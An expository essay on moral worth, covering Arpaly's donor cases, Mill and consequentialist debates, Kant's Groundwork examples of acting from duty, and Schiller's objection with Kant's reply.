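# Moral worth: right acts done from duty, inclination or self-interest

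## Right acts, motives and what moral worth means

Moral worth is the moral credit a person deserves for a particular right act, as distinct from the act's rightness. The term comes from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, and philosophers still disagree about which motives earn this credit. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, describes two people who donate the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged her to. Arpaly holds that the two donors do not deserve the same praise, even though their money does the same good.

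The case separates three easily confused questions: whether giving the money was right, how much credit the donor deserves, and whether she is a good person in general. The accountant's client did the right thing but deserves little credit for it. If she has also spent ten years looking after a sick neighbour, at real sacrifice to herself, she is a good person who made one donation for tax reasons. The compassionate donor may bully her staff, which would count against her character but would not change her motive for the gift.

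Arpaly uses "moral desirability" to cover whether an act is right or wrong, how serious a wrong it is, and whether it is the best act available. Two acts can be equal in moral desirability but differ in moral worth.

The line between credit for an act and goodness of character is harder to draw, because people use a person's record as evidence of her motives. Arpaly imagines Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. His record counts in his favour because it suggests that he is devoted to his students. It would count for much less if it turned out that he was following a blind work ethic, and would have been just as diligent managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. On Arpaly's account, a steady habit matters only as an unreliable sign of how much Steve cares, and adds nothing by itself to the worth of what he does on a given morning.

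Philosophers also disagree about what affects the credit a person deserves for an act and what affects only how praiseworthy her character is. Suppose two people do the same right act in the same circumstances, but one cares more about the people she helps. Arpaly gives her more credit for the act. Zoë Johnson King, quoted in Tal and Tierney's *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (2023), thinks her greater concern makes her character more praiseworthy but doesn't increase the credit she deserves for the act.

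### The basic terms

A motivating reason is a consideration for which someone acted. For the accountant's client, it was that the gift would lower her tax bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) contrasts motivating reasons with normative reasons, which are, roughly, considerations that favour an act. The fact that hungry people will eat is a normative reason for both donors to give, but a motivating reason for only one.

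A right-making feature is a fact about an act that makes it right, such as the fact that a donation will feed someone who is hungry. Tal and Tierney describe these features as the ground-level facts on which an act's rightness rests, so the rightness is not itself one of them. We can add a third donor to Arpaly's pair, a woman who feels no particular pity and gives because she has concluded that giving is the right thing to do. The compassionate donor is moved by the hunger, while the third donor is moved by the rightness of relieving it. Current accounts of moral worth divide mainly over whether both of these donors deserve credit or only one does.

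Inclination (German *Neigung*) is Kant's word for any desire or liking that does not come from reason, including sympathy. A person who shares her umbrella because she feels sorry for a stranger acts from inclination, and so does a person who eats a peach because she likes peaches. Arpaly's example is less neutral than it looks, because she takes it as obvious that the compassionate donor deserves more credit than the tax-minded one. On the usual reading of Kant, both donors act from inclination, and neither gift has moral worth.

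Kant spoke of moral worth only in connection with good acts, but Arpaly extends the term to wrong acts, so that a blameworthy act has negative moral worth. In her example, someone who snaps at colleagues because she has just had terrible news may deserve less blame than a genius who snaps at them because she is indifferent to "lesser minds". Tal and Tierney call the negative property "moral counterworth". They note that the literature has dealt almost entirely with right acts, and they think this is a mistake because judgements about blame may be firmer than judgements about praise.

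### Deserving praise and being useful to praise

In Arpaly's terms, the moral worth of an act is the extent to which the agent deserves praise or blame for it. This differs from the extent to which anyone should praise or blame her, and from how much praise she actually receives. Oxfam might do well to print the tax-minded donor's name in its newsletter even if her act deserves no praise, because other wealthy people will see it and ask their own accountants about giving. The compassionate donor may deserve praise but be so shy that thanking her in public would be unkind. Neither the benefit of publicity nor the donor's shyness affects what the two women deserve.

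Kant relied on a similar distinction when he wrote that some motives deserve "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Arpaly, in *Moral Worth: You Can't Have It Both Ways*, takes "praise" here to mean a response that it is morally good to give because it strengthens a motive that tends to produce right acts. Esteem is what the agent has earned. On this reading, Kant could consistently urge people to cultivate compassion and a sense of honour, because these inclinations will often lead to the right act before duty is needed, while denying that acts done from them have moral worth. Kant's esteem corresponds to what contemporary philosophers call "praiseworthiness", and readers who miss this can think he was more grudging about kindness than he was.

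Some philosophers reject the distinction. They hold that calling someone responsible is just saying that praising or blaming her would do some good. This is a minority view, and it plays little part in the debate about moral worth.

### Mill on motive and intention

Arpaly thinks the common classroom summary, that Kantians care about motives and utilitarians care about results, is wrong about both. If it were right, moral worth would be a subject only for Kantians. Kant never denied that a shopkeeper who charges fair prices for profit does the right thing, so he did not make rightness depend on motive. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that best promotes happiness, is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act's rightness depends on its consequences. The most famous utilitarian also wrote at some length about motives.

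Critics complained that utilitarianism asked too much of people because it seemed to require them always to act from a wish to promote the general good. Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* that these critics had confused the rule of action with the motive for it. Ethics tells people what their duties are, he argued, but no system of ethics requires a feeling of duty to be the sole motive of everything they do. He held that people do ninety-nine in a hundred of their actions from other motives, and he saw nothing wrong with that so long as the actions break no rule of duty. A man who saves someone from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of a reward. Mill wrote that the motive has "nothing to do with the morality of the action", though it has much to do with the worth of the agent.

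The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected with a case of his own. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and the tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him. Davies said that calling this rescue a morally right action would surely not help clarity. Mill answered in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention. The intention is what the agent wills to do, and the morality of the act depends entirely on it. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it. On Mill's view, the tyrant and an ordinary rescuer perform different acts, not the same act from different motives, because pulling the man out of the water is only the first step in torturing him, and the whole of that act is far worse than letting him drown.

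The reply works for the tyrant, but it leaves some doubt about what counts as an "intention". The accountant's client also plans to pay less tax. If plans help determine which act a person performs, one could say that the two Oxfam donors did different things. Mill can accept this. Paying less tax lawfully harms nobody, so including it in the description of the act does not make the act less right, whereas including torture plainly does. His argument needs some differences of motive to have no effect on whether an act is right, and the Oxfam donors are as good an example of that as the paid and unpaid lifesavers.

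It is less clear that Mill had moral worth in exactly this sense in mind. He says that motive matters greatly to how we judge the agent, and matters most when it indicates a settled "disposition", a bent of character likely to produce useful or harmful acts. That sounds closer to asking whether someone is a good person than to asking what she deserves for one gift. Arpaly claims only that it is "not implausible" to read him as letting motive affect the moral worth of acts, and her larger point does not need Mill's agreement. A utilitarian can hold that giving to charity is desirable because it promotes happiness, and also that a person who gives from a desire to promote happiness deserves more praise than one who is thinking about tax. These claims are consistent because the first is about how desirable acts are and the second is about how much credit people deserve for doing them.

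### Whether consequentialists can give right motives a special status

Although the two claims are consistent, some philosophers think that certain consequentialists have trouble holding both. "Self-effacing" consequentialists think that the world goes better when people do not aim at the best consequences, and act instead from motives such as love for their friends or honesty. On this view, good consequences make an act right, but people ought to act from other motives. If an act earns credit only when someone does it for the features that make it right, people with the recommended motives will get no credit for their right acts. Critics conclude that a self-effacing consequentialist cannot say what seems obviously true, that acting for the right reason gives an act a special standing.

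Sharadin (2018), in *Consequentialism and Moral Worth*, disputes this. According to his critic Richard Chappell, Sharadin rejects the assumption that the "right reasons" must be the right-making ones. He holds that a consequentialist should count as right reasons whatever motives it would be best for people to have. Acts done from those motives then have moral worth, and the conflict disappears. Sharadin counts it against the rival account that it could, in rare circumstances, oblige people to act unworthily.

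Chappell (2018), in *Consequentialism, Moral Worth, and the Fitting/Fortunate Distinction*, replies that this confuses two ways of assessing a motive. A motive is fortunate if it is good overall that someone has it. It is fitting if it reflects an orientation toward the good, and it may deserve esteem on that basis. To show that a motive can be fortunate without being fitting, Chappell imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless you acquire and keep the demon's own vicious motives, and who offers you a pill that produces them. A good person cares more about the world than about the purity of her own character, so she swallows the pill. From then on she wants to corrupt the virtuous and make innocent people suffer. Her new motives are extremely fortunate, because they keep the world in existence, but they are also contemptible. On Chappell's view, an obligation to make oneself unworthy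 is a feature of an unlucky situation that a good theory should be able to describe, so it is no objection to a theory that it implies such an obligation.

The case is far-fetched, but it refutes the position that Chappell attributes to Sharadin. If the motives that earn credit are the same as the motives it is best to have, there can be no case in which they differ, yet a suitable threat could make any motive the best one to have.

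The demon case does not settle a more ordinary worry, about someone who pulls a child out of a pond because the child is drowning and never thinks about the general happiness. Most people would give her full credit. Yet if the rescue is right only because it maximises overall happiness, she did not act for the feature that makes it right. Chappell believes that consequentialism is compatible with tying credit to right-making features if those features are identified properly, though he calls this view heterodox. One way would be to count the child's own welfare as a right-making feature, and not only its contribution to a total.

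Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, also ties credit to right-making reasons, and defends the idea on grounds that she thinks do not depend on any particular theory of right and wrong. But she finds that it has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism or similar theories. Since she doubts that utilitarians could produce an equally plausible account of moral worth, she treats these implications as an objection to utilitarianism. Arpaly, by contrast, accepts that if utilitarianism is true and credit goes to those who act on right-making features, then the motive that earns credit is the will to maximise utility.

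Consequentialists can therefore agree that the two Oxfam donors deserve different credit. Which account of the difference consequentialists can accept is still in dispute, and it depends on what they think makes acts right. Arpaly concedes that her own theory cannot be complete until philosophers know which property makes acts right.

### The main positions

Kant held that a right act has moral worth only when the agent does it from duty, that is, because duty requires it. Friedrich Schiller objected that this devalues kindness. Richard Henson argued that an act can still have moral worth when inclination also favoured it, provided that the motive of duty was present and would have been enough on its own. In Barbara Herman's reconstruction of Kant, the agent must have an interest in the act's rightness that makes it no accident that the act is right. On the right-reasons view of Arpaly and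 Markovits, a right act has moral worth when the agent did it for the features that make it right, whether or not she thought it right.

On the rightness view, an act has moral worth only if the agent did it because it was right. Paulina Sliwa's version also requires her to know that it is right, while Johnson King's requires only that she do the right thing deliberately. Tal and Tierney hold that both kinds of motive can affect an act's moral worth, while Arpaly, in her later paper, argues that at most one kind can confer it.

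## Kant: an act has moral worth only when done from duty

Kant defends the motive of duty in a few pages near the beginning of *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). His examples run from 4:397 to 4:399, the volume and page numbers scholars cite from the Academy edition, the standard German text.

In the first section of the *Groundwork*, Kant starts from beliefs he attributes to ordinary people and looks for the principle behind them. Christine Korsgaard, in her introduction to Mary Gregor's translation, *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1998), describes his aim as finding out what a proof that people have duties would have to establish. He does not yet attempt that proof. He uses the examples to isolate the motive of duty, so that he can ask what principle a person follows when she acts from duty alone.

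### The good will

Kant begins by claiming that only a good will is good "without limitation". Intelligence and courage are usually worth having, but they can do great harm in someone whose will is bad, and a scoundrel's self-control makes him more dangerous. Wealth, health and even happiness can make people arrogant. A good will is good because of how it wills, not because of what it achieves. Kant thinks that if a person with a good will used every means in her power and bad luck still prevented her from accomplishing anything, her will would still "shine like a jewel".

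The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* describes this as a commitment, above all else, to doing what morality requires. It would never be reasonable to give up this commitment for some other good, but people should set courage aside when it would serve an injustice.

Human beings have desires that can lead them away from what morality requires, so they experience its requirements as constraints. For Kant, duty is what a good will involves for such beings. A perfectly good will, such as God's, would do the right thing without constraint and so would have no duties. Kant turns to duty at 4:397 because he thinks obstacles make a good will easier to see.

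### The shopkeeper

Kant passes over acts contrary to duty, however useful, because he thinks nobody could have done them from duty. He also sets aside acts that conform to duty when the agent has no immediate inclination to do them, meaning that she doesn't want to do them for their own sake, and does them only because of some other inclination. In these cases, he says, it is easy to tell whether she acted from duty or from self-interest. It is much harder when she has an immediate inclination to do what duty requires.

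He then describes a merchant with a busy shop who keeps one fixed price for everybody, so that a child can buy as cheaply as anyone else. The merchant treats his customers honestly, but Kant says this is not enough to make us believe that he acted from duty, because his own advantage required the same thing. Nor can we assume that he treats them equally out of love. Kant concludes that the merchant acted purely from self-interest. The donor whose accountant recommended a gift to Oxfam had the same motive.

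Readers disagree about whether the shopkeeper is an easy case or a hard one. Kant introduces him with "for example" right after discussing the hard cases, which suggests that he is one of them. But the details make him an easy case, since Kant denies that we can credit him with any immediate inclination. Korsgaard reads him this way and says that Kant mentions him only to set him aside. Velleman gives him a larger role in *Reading Kant's Groundwork*, treating him as someone whose duty and inclination coincide. He contrasts him with a second shopkeeper who would like to shortchange his customers but doesn't, solely because it is forbidden. Kant's text has no second shopkeeper, and Korsgaard's reading fits the details better. If she is right, the shopkeeper does little to support Kant's more surprising claim that people who want to do the right thing for its own sake may also lack moral worth.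 That claim depends on the remaining examples.

### The man who preserves his life without loving it

Kant holds that people have a duty to preserve their lives, and that everyone also has an immediate inclination to do so. Most people take anxious care of themselves from this inclination rather than from duty, so their care has no moral worth even though it conforms with duty.

He then imagines a man whose misfortunes and hopeless grief have taken away his taste for life. The man is strong-willed, and more indignant at his fate than dejected. He wishes for death but keeps himself alive, though not from inclination or fear. Kant concludes that this man's maxim, the principle on which he acts, has moral content. An observer might see no difference between his conduct and his neighbour's, since both men take ordinary care to stay alive.

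### The philanthropist before and after his grief

Kant says that some people are so sympathetic by nature that they delight in spreading joy, "without any other motive of vanity or self-interest". He still denies that their kind acts have true moral worth, however dutiful and amiable the acts may be. He compares sympathy to the desire for honour, which deserves "praise and encouragement but not esteem" when it happens to lead someone to do something useful and right.

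Kant then supposes that grief clouds the philanthropist's mind and extinguishes his sympathy for others. The man still has the means to help people, but he is too occupied with his own troubles to be moved by theirs. He "tears himself out of this deadly insensibility" and helps anyway, without any inclination, simply from duty. Kant says his act now has genuine moral worth for the first time.

Kant also considers a man who never had much sympathy for others. He is honest but cold by temperament, perhaps because he bears his own sufferings patiently and expects other people to do the same. Kant thinks this man too can find a source of worth in himself by helping others from duty, and that "the worth of character" begins here.

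Readers have often taken these examples to mean that duty must struggle against inclination, or that people would be better if they stopped liking those they help. Schiller mocks Kant on this basis in an epigram. Korsgaard calls this interpretation a common misreading. She argues that Kant picks cases where duty works alone because he wants a clear view of it, not because he thinks other motives prevent a person from acting from duty. Kant's wording is consistent with her account. He compares a man moved by sympathy with the same man moved by duty once the sympathy has gone, and doesn't discuss a man who has both motives at once. Henson and Herman later took up that case.

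Kant also leaves unclear how esteem compares with praise. Arpaly took praise to be encouragement for a useful motive, and esteem to be what an agent has earned. Velleman thinks they are two ways of appreciating an act. Kant calls the worth of character "incomparably the highest", and Velleman takes "incomparably" literally. He suggests that to esteem an act is to value it as special without judging it better than an act of kindness, just as parents may value each of their children as special and refuse to rank them. This explains how Kant could esteem the grieving man without wishing the grief on anyone. But Kant also writes that the cold man can give himself "a far higher worth" than a good-natured temperament might have. That sounds like a ranking, so Velleman has to maintain that "higher" here doesn't mean "better".

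### The gout sufferer and love that can be commanded

Kant's next example is a man with gout. Kant thinks people have at least an indirect duty to secure their own happiness, because misery tempts them to neglect their other duties. Everyone also wants to be happy, but happiness is the satisfaction of all a person's inclinations together, and nobody has a definite idea of what that would involve. The pleasure of a particular meal is definite and available now. So the man may choose to enjoy what he likes and put up with the pain, since he doubts good health would make him happy enough to justify the sacrifice.

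Kant does not call this choice irrational, but he holds that the man still has a duty to promote his own happiness, even if the general desire for happiness fails to move him and health counts for little in his calculations. If he looks after himself from this duty, his conduct has moral worth for the first time. The example is odd because the duty is to promote something everyone already wants. It works only because a vague desire for happiness can be weaker than a definite desire for dinner, which leaves duty as the man's only motive to protect his health.

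Kant uses the same distinction to interpret the biblical command to love one's neighbour, and even one's enemy. People cannot feel affection on command, but they can do good to others from duty, even to those they strongly dislike. Kant calls this practical love and takes the command to require it. He calls affection "pathological" love, meaning that it depends on feeling, not that it is unhealthy.

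### The three propositions about duty

After these cases, Kant states a "second" and a "third" proposition about duty, but he never says what the first one was. According to Timmermann, this omission "has baffled generations of interpreters". Most commentators think the first proposition is that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty.

The second proposition is that the worth of an act done from duty depends on the person's maxim and not on the purpose she hopes to achieve. A dutiful person still cares whether she helps others. Korsgaard explains that the sympathetic man and the dutiful woman have the same purpose, which is to help. He adopts it because he enjoys helping, while she adopts it because she thinks that other people's needs make a claim on her. Her purpose isn't "to do her duty", any more than his is to please himself. Their maxims differ because a maxim includes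 the reason for adopting a purpose.

Kant's third proposition defines duty as "the necessity of an action from respect for the law." The action is necessary in the sense that we must do it whether or not we want to. Kant explains in a footnote that respect is a feeling that a person produces in herself through reason when she recognises that a law binds her, whereas inclination and fear come from things that affect her.

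Kant says that this definition follows from the first two propositions. Schönecker (2001), in *What is the 'First Proposition' Regarding Duty in Kant's Grundlegung?*, points out that it is hard to see how on the usual view of the first proposition, because the definition mentions respect and neither of the supposed premises does. H. J. Paton had noticed the same gap and thought the definition would not follow unless one read much more into the premises. Schönecker instead takes the missing first proposition to be that an act from duty is an act from respect for the moral law. The definition then combines respect, from this proposition, with the law, from the proposition about maxims.

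Henry Allison objected that the examples could not be about respect, because respect for the law presupposes the idea of a law, which Kant introduces only afterwards, when he writes about a "principle of the will". Schönecker (2012), in *Once Again*, replies that if Kant can call a law a principle, he can also call respect duty.

Schönecker also suggests that the definition could be the conclusion of a strict deduction:

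- Considered subjectively, or from the agent's side, duties are acts from duty, and acts from duty are acts from respect for the moral law.
- Considered objectively, duties are acts that a formal principle makes necessary, and this principle is the moral law.
- Duty is therefore the necessity of an act from respect for the law.

This makes the inference work, but it is hard to accept that duties just are acts from duty, even with the qualification "considered subjectively", because the shopkeeper did his duty without acting from duty.

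In *The Motive of Duty and Kantian Moral Worth*, Kahn thinks there are grounds for identifying the missing proposition with the section's opening sentence, which is about the good will. He holds that acting from duty has special worth because it is an instance of good willing, and a good will is the only unconditional good. Schönecker's main objection is that the other two propositions are about duty, which Kant takes up only later in the section. The dispute concerns how Kant gets from his conclusions about the shopkeeper and the philanthropist to his definition, and does not affect the conclusions themselves.

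### The argument against inclination

Kant doesn't set out his argument against inclination in numbered steps, but we can reconstruct it from what he says between 4:393 and 4:401:

1. An act has moral worth only if it expresses a good will.
2. A good will is good in itself, whatever it achieves and whatever the circumstances.
3. So an act's moral worth cannot come from its effects, or from the agent's aim of producing them. It must come from the principle on which she acts.
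4. What determines a person's will is either a formal principle, which holds whatever she happens to want, or a material incentive, which is some object that she wants.
5. If she acts from inclination, she acts on her principle because she wants the object. She would have no reason to follow it if she stopped wanting the object, or if the act no longer served to get it.
6. A will that depends on such conditions is not good in all circumstances, so an act from inclination does not express a good will.
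7. An act done from inclination therefore has no moral worth. If an act has moral worth, the agent did it from respect for the law, which is to say from duty.

Kant supports the third step by observing that other causes could have brought about the same effects, including other people's happiness. Good weather can make a farmer as happy as a neighbour's help can, but the weather has no good will.

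The fourth and fifth steps are the easiest to dispute. Kant holds that either a formal principle or a material incentive must determine the will. But someone may help a stranger because he is in pain. Her desire to help may be how his pain moves her, rather than a condition she places on taking it seriously. Korsgaard defends Kant by saying that the sympathetic man chooses to help only because he wants to, and so lets his desires select his ends. This is plausible for a man who helps when he is in the mood, but less so for one who would be ashamed to give "I felt like it" as his reason.

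### Luck and credit

Kant has two objections to inclination, and either can support the argument. The first is that inclination leads to right acts only by luck. In the preface (4:390), he says that an act is morally good only if the agent does it for the sake of the moral law. Otherwise its conformity to the law is "only contingent and precarious", since a non-moral motive will sometimes produce lawful acts but more often unlawful ones. He makes the same point in his comparison with the desire for honour, which deserves praise only when it "fortunately" leads to something that serves the common good.

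Kant's other objection is that people cannot earn esteem for their inclinations, because they merely find themselves with them. The philanthropist is sympathetic by nature, and the cold man is not. But the cold man has the advantage of finding in himself a source from which to give himself worth. At 4:400 Kant says that we can approve of an inclination, or even love it if it belongs to someone else and works in our favour, but we cannot respect it. We can respect only what is connected with the will as its ground, never what is merely an effect.

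Each of these complaints can apply without the other. Suppose a woman was born with a sympathy that she felt whenever helping was right and never when it was wrong. She would be lucky to have such a temperament, but it would not be luck that it led her to the right act on a given occasion. Kant could still say that she had done nothing to earn esteem for it. Now suppose a callous man spent years making himself kinder. He may well deserve credit for his sympathy, but it will still sometimes lead him to do the wrong thing.

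Both complaints can also be made against the motive of duty. A person who acts from duty may be mistaken about what her duty is, and then she too needs luck to do the right thing. McCarty (2015), in *Duty and Moral Worth*, accepts that such mistakes happen and holds that a wrong act can have moral worth if the agent did it because she thought it was her duty. Kant, however, thought that ordinary people could tell right from wrong about as well as any philosopher, which helps to explain why he denied that anyone could act from duty and contrary to it at the same time.

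The grieving philanthropist needs a good deal of resolve to turn from his own troubles, and Kant lists resoluteness among the qualities of temperament. If nature distributes resolve as unevenly as sympathy, it is not obvious why only resolve should count towards esteem. Kant would have to answer that the esteem is for the man's principle, and that his resolve only helps him carry it out. This fits Kant's claim that a good will keeps its full worth even when it accomplishes nothing. However, Kant also says that a good will is more than a wish and has to summon every means in its control, which some people will find much harder than others through no fault of their own.

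### Whether sympathy and profit fail for the same reason

Kant puts sympathy "on the same footing" as other inclinations. His example is the desire for honour, but his argument applies equally to the desire for profit. This seems fair if his objection is that inclinations earn no credit. The shopkeeper happens to want money, the philanthropist happens to want other people to be happy, and on Kant's view neither can claim esteem for that.

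If the complaint is about luck, the two cases are less alike. The shopkeeper is honest because he has many customers and a reputation to protect. The same motive would lead him to overcharge a child who was passing through town and would never return. The philanthropist wants other people to be better off, and the duty of beneficence is a duty to make them so, so his motive is connected to the purpose of the duty. Kindness can still go wrong. An examiner might pass a failing medical student out of pity, and the philanthropist himself stops caring once grief overwhelms him. But Kant's statement that non-moral motives produce wrong acts more often than right ones is much more plausible for greed than for kindness.

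Kant could reply that even if sympathy led people to the right act ninety-nine times in a hundred, they would not be doing it because it was right. That is true, but the reply depends on a further claim instead of on sympathy's unreliability. The claim is that only a concern for duty connects a person to the rightness of what she does, and it needs its own defence.

The shopkeeper also has a fault that the philanthropist lacks. Korsgaard notes that the philanthropist, like the dutiful person, helps for the sake of helping, whereas the shopkeeper is honest only as a means to something else. Kant accordingly calls the shopkeeper's act merely self-interested, but says that the philanthropist's is amiable and deserves praise.

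McCarty thinks that Kant could accept that acts of kindness are morally admirable because they show a virtuous character, even though they lack what he calls moral worth. On this reading, Kant expects people to do their duty, which is sometimes to be kind, but doesn't expect them to aim at moral worth in everything they do. This makes his view of the philanthropist much less harsh. But if kindness can be morally admirable in its own right, Kant also needs to explain why the value it lacks should be the highest of all.

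### Whether anyone can know that duty was the motive

In his examples, Kant tells us what moves each person. But at the start of the second section, he concedes that experience can never establish "with complete certainty" that even one dutiful act rested solely on moral grounds (4:407).

Examining our own motives doesn't remove the doubt. Even when we search carefully and find no motive except duty strong enough to have moved us to a good act that required great sacrifice, Kant says we cannot safely conclude that duty was the cause. A hidden impulse of self-love that looked like duty may have moved us instead, and we like to credit ourselves with noble motives. For Kant, moral worth depends on inner principles "which one does not see", whether one is the agent or an observer.

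We would be identifying duty by elimination, which is unreliable with real people. Kant can stipulate that only duty remains once the philanthropist loses his sympathy, but a real man who kept giving money away while grieving might be protecting his image of himself as generous, perhaps without knowing it. According to Korsgaard, this doesn't damage the argument of the first section, because the examples were never meant as evidence about how people behave. Kant asks what value an act would have if someone did it from duty, and he can ask this even if nobody ever has.

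Kant also suspects that self-interest lies behind acts that conform to duty. He is willing to grant, "from love of humanity", that most of what people do conforms to duty, but he says that when he looks more closely at their thoughts, he keeps running into "the dear self". This is a stronger claim than the one about certainty, and his own argument gives it little support. If motives are as well hidden as he says, we cannot be certain that a good act was selfish either.

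Kant did not think that any of this weakened the demands of duty, because they concern what people ought to do and do not depend on what people have actually done. For example, he writes that everyone can be required to be completely honest with a friend, even if there has never yet been an honest friend.

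## Schiller's objection that Kant devalues kindness

Friedrich Schiller, the German poet and playwright, wrote the best-known joke about Kant's ethics. It takes up two couplets in the *Xenien*, a collection of satirical verses that he and Goethe published in a literary almanac for 1797. In the first couplet, a man says that he gladly serves his friends, but unfortunately does so from inclination, and it often bothers him that he is therefore not virtuous. In the second, an adviser tells him that his only remedy is to try to despise his friends, and then do with disgust what duty commands.

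In English versions, the man usually helps "with pleasure". The German word, which Paul Carus prints alongside his translation in *Goethe and Schiller's Xenions* (1915), is *Neigung*, Kant's term for inclination. Strictly, the man helps "with" inclination, but not necessarily because of it. Kant denies his help moral worth only if he helps because of inclination.

In the joke, Schiller accuses Kant of treating it as a defect to like doing one's duty, of recommending that people dislike it, and of ranking the cold helper above the warm one.

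### Testing the joke against the *Groundwork*

Kant's text gives some support to the charge that he thinks it a defect to like one's duty. *Kant on Moral Worth* (Simmons 1989) quotes his claim that an act done from duty has to set aside the influence of inclination altogether (4:400). But a person can set aside the influence of a feeling without getting rid of the feeling. A referee who hopes the home team will win can still award it a penalty simply because there was a foul. Kant's remark that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations (4:428) is harder to defend. He later wrote in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, however, that natural inclinations are good in themselves and that it would be wrong to try to root them out.

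Even if Kant lets people have warm feelings, he seems to deny moral worth to actions done from those feelings. Isserow (2022), in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, calls this the "One Feeling Too Few" problem. People who help others out of the goodness of their hearts usually strike us as especially good candidates for esteem.

Kant never suggests in the *Groundwork* that anyone should dislike their duty or try to lose their sympathy. The adviser's remedy wouldn't work on Kant's terms anyway, because a man who taught himself to despise his friends in order to count as virtuous would be acting for the sake of his own moral record, which is a form of self-love.

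Kant is most vulnerable to the charge about the cold helper because he wrote of the cold man's "far higher worth". He ranks the cold man's dutiful act above the act of a warm man moved only by sympathy, and many readers think this is a mistake. But the remark doesn't place the cold man above someone who helps from duty and is also fond of the people she helps.

Simmons tries to soften the ranking by separating the worth of acts from the worth of persons. Suppose a mother feeds her child out of love, but is also committed on principle to caring for the child and would do it even if her love failed. On Simmons's reading of Kant, she is morally worthy because she has adopted the right principle, but her act still has no moral worth because she didn't do it from duty.

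Schiller probably did not believe Kant held the views in the joke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friedrich Schiller*, the joke is a caricature, and Schiller almost certainly did not think duty and inclination were incompatible for Kant. Beiser (2005), in *Dispute with Kant*, thinks Schiller was making fun of a common misunderstanding of Kant, and cites a letter of June 1794 in which Schiller told Kant he had wanted to correct it. By the time the joke appeared, Schiller had published a serious essay on the subject and Kant had answered it.

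### Schiller's serious position

That essay is *On Grace and Dignity* (1793), which English readers can find in Schiller's *The Aesthetical Essays*. He begins by agreeing with the "rigorists", the moralists who make no concessions to inclination, that wanting to do what duty requires does not guarantee that a person acts from duty. He says this is why rigorists prefer cases in which inclination opposes duty, since they can then be sure that inclination did not motivate the act. In a letter of December 1793 to his patron, Prince von Augustenburg, he goes further and says that an act counts as moral only if it is done from respect for the moral law, and not if it is done from inclination, however refined. Schiller therefore agrees with Kant about the moral worth of acts and does not hold the objection now named after him.

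Schiller disagrees with Kant about what sort of person one should become. He thinks the human task is to be moral, which takes more than performing separate moral acts, and he defines virtue as "an inclination for duty". He thinks a person's reason and feelings can be related in only three ways. She can keep her feelings under strict surveillance, as a monarch does his subjects, she can let them rule her, like a mob, or her reason and feelings can agree, which is the best state. When they agree, other people can see an ease in the way she moves and speaks, which Schiller calls grace.

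Schiller defends this ideal by arguing that nature made human beings both rational and sensuous, so nobody should perfect one side by crushing the other. He also thinks that morality is secure only when it has become second nature. He compares inclination to an enemy, who can get up again if merely knocked down but is truly beaten once reconciled. A man who has to force down his temper every day will eventually be too tired to do it. Schiller also argues that we want moral conduct to look free, and the strain of subduing one's feelings shows in the body. Winegar, in *An Unfamiliar and Positive Law*, thinks this aesthetic argument is the root of Schiller's position.

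Schiller complains that Kant presented duty harshly enough to tempt a weak mind towards a gloomy, monkish life. He partly excuses Kant, who was writing against moralists who had reduced virtue to pleasure. Schiller says this made Kant the Draco of his age, after the Athenian lawgiver known for severe penalties. But he thinks that because selfish inclinations so often pass for virtue, Kant came to distrust unselfish ones too. As a result, the moral law, which people give to themselves, seemed like an order from somebody else.

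Schiller calls his ideal person a "beautiful soul". Her moral sense has shaped her feelings so thoroughly that she can let them guide her without fear that they will conflict with duty. She performs painful duties as easily as if she were acting on instinct, and it never occurs to her that she could act otherwise. Schiller contrasts her with a pupil of moral rules who can justify every step he takes. He compares the pupil's life to a drawing in stiff, correct lines and hers to a painting by Titian. In a letter that Winegar quotes, Schiller describes a traveller who finds a wounded man on the road, puts down his load and offers to carry him to the next village. When asked what will happen to the load, the traveller says that he doesn't know and doesn't much care, but he knows that the man needs help and that he is obliged to give it.

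Yet Schiller denies that spontaneous kindness has moral worth. He thinks that satisfying an impulse never earns credit, so he gives the beautiful soul no credit for any particular act. Her only merit is to be the person she is. He also distinguishes her from people whose kindness comes from natural temperament, since she acquired her inclination for duty through moral education. Neither the compassionate Oxfam donor nor the philanthropist before his grief is necessarily a beautiful soul.

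Commentators disagree about how far Schiller departs from Kant here. Beiser argues that by "inclination" Schiller means the manner in which a person acts, gladly or grudgingly, and not her motive. Two people might visit a sick friend out of duty, one resentfully and the other happily. On this reading, Schiller accepts Kant's account of moral acts and adds an account of moral character. Winegar thinks the inclination is a motive, since the beautiful soul is attracted to acts because they are duties. His reading better explains why Schiller refuses to credit her for her acts. If inclination affected only her manner, her motive would still be duty, and her acts would have as much moral worth as anyone's.

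Schiller did not think anyone could be a beautiful soul all the time. When a strong emotion conflicts with duty, even the best person has to master it by force, and she then shows dignity rather than grace. Winegar borrows Beiser's example of a father whose duty compels him to send his son to certain death in war. It would be horrible if the father did this with ease.

### Kant's reply

Kant answered in a long note to the second edition of the *Religion* (6:23–24). He called the essay masterly and said that he and Schiller agreed on the most important principles. But he refused to connect grace with the concept of duty, because duty involves unconditional necessity and grace involves freedom from constraint. He compared the majesty of the moral law to that of the law given on Mount Sinai, which inspires awe rather than dread. In morality, however, the master is within us, which Kant says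 gives us a feeling of our own sublimity that "enraptures us more than any beauty".

Kant then conceded a good deal to Schiller. He held that virtue is a firm disposition to do one's duty, and that a joyful heart is a sign that the disposition is genuine. Someone who does her duty in fear and dejection, he thought, has a slavish frame of mind and a hidden hatred of the law. If the man in the epigram followed his adviser's remedy, he would acquire this frame of mind.

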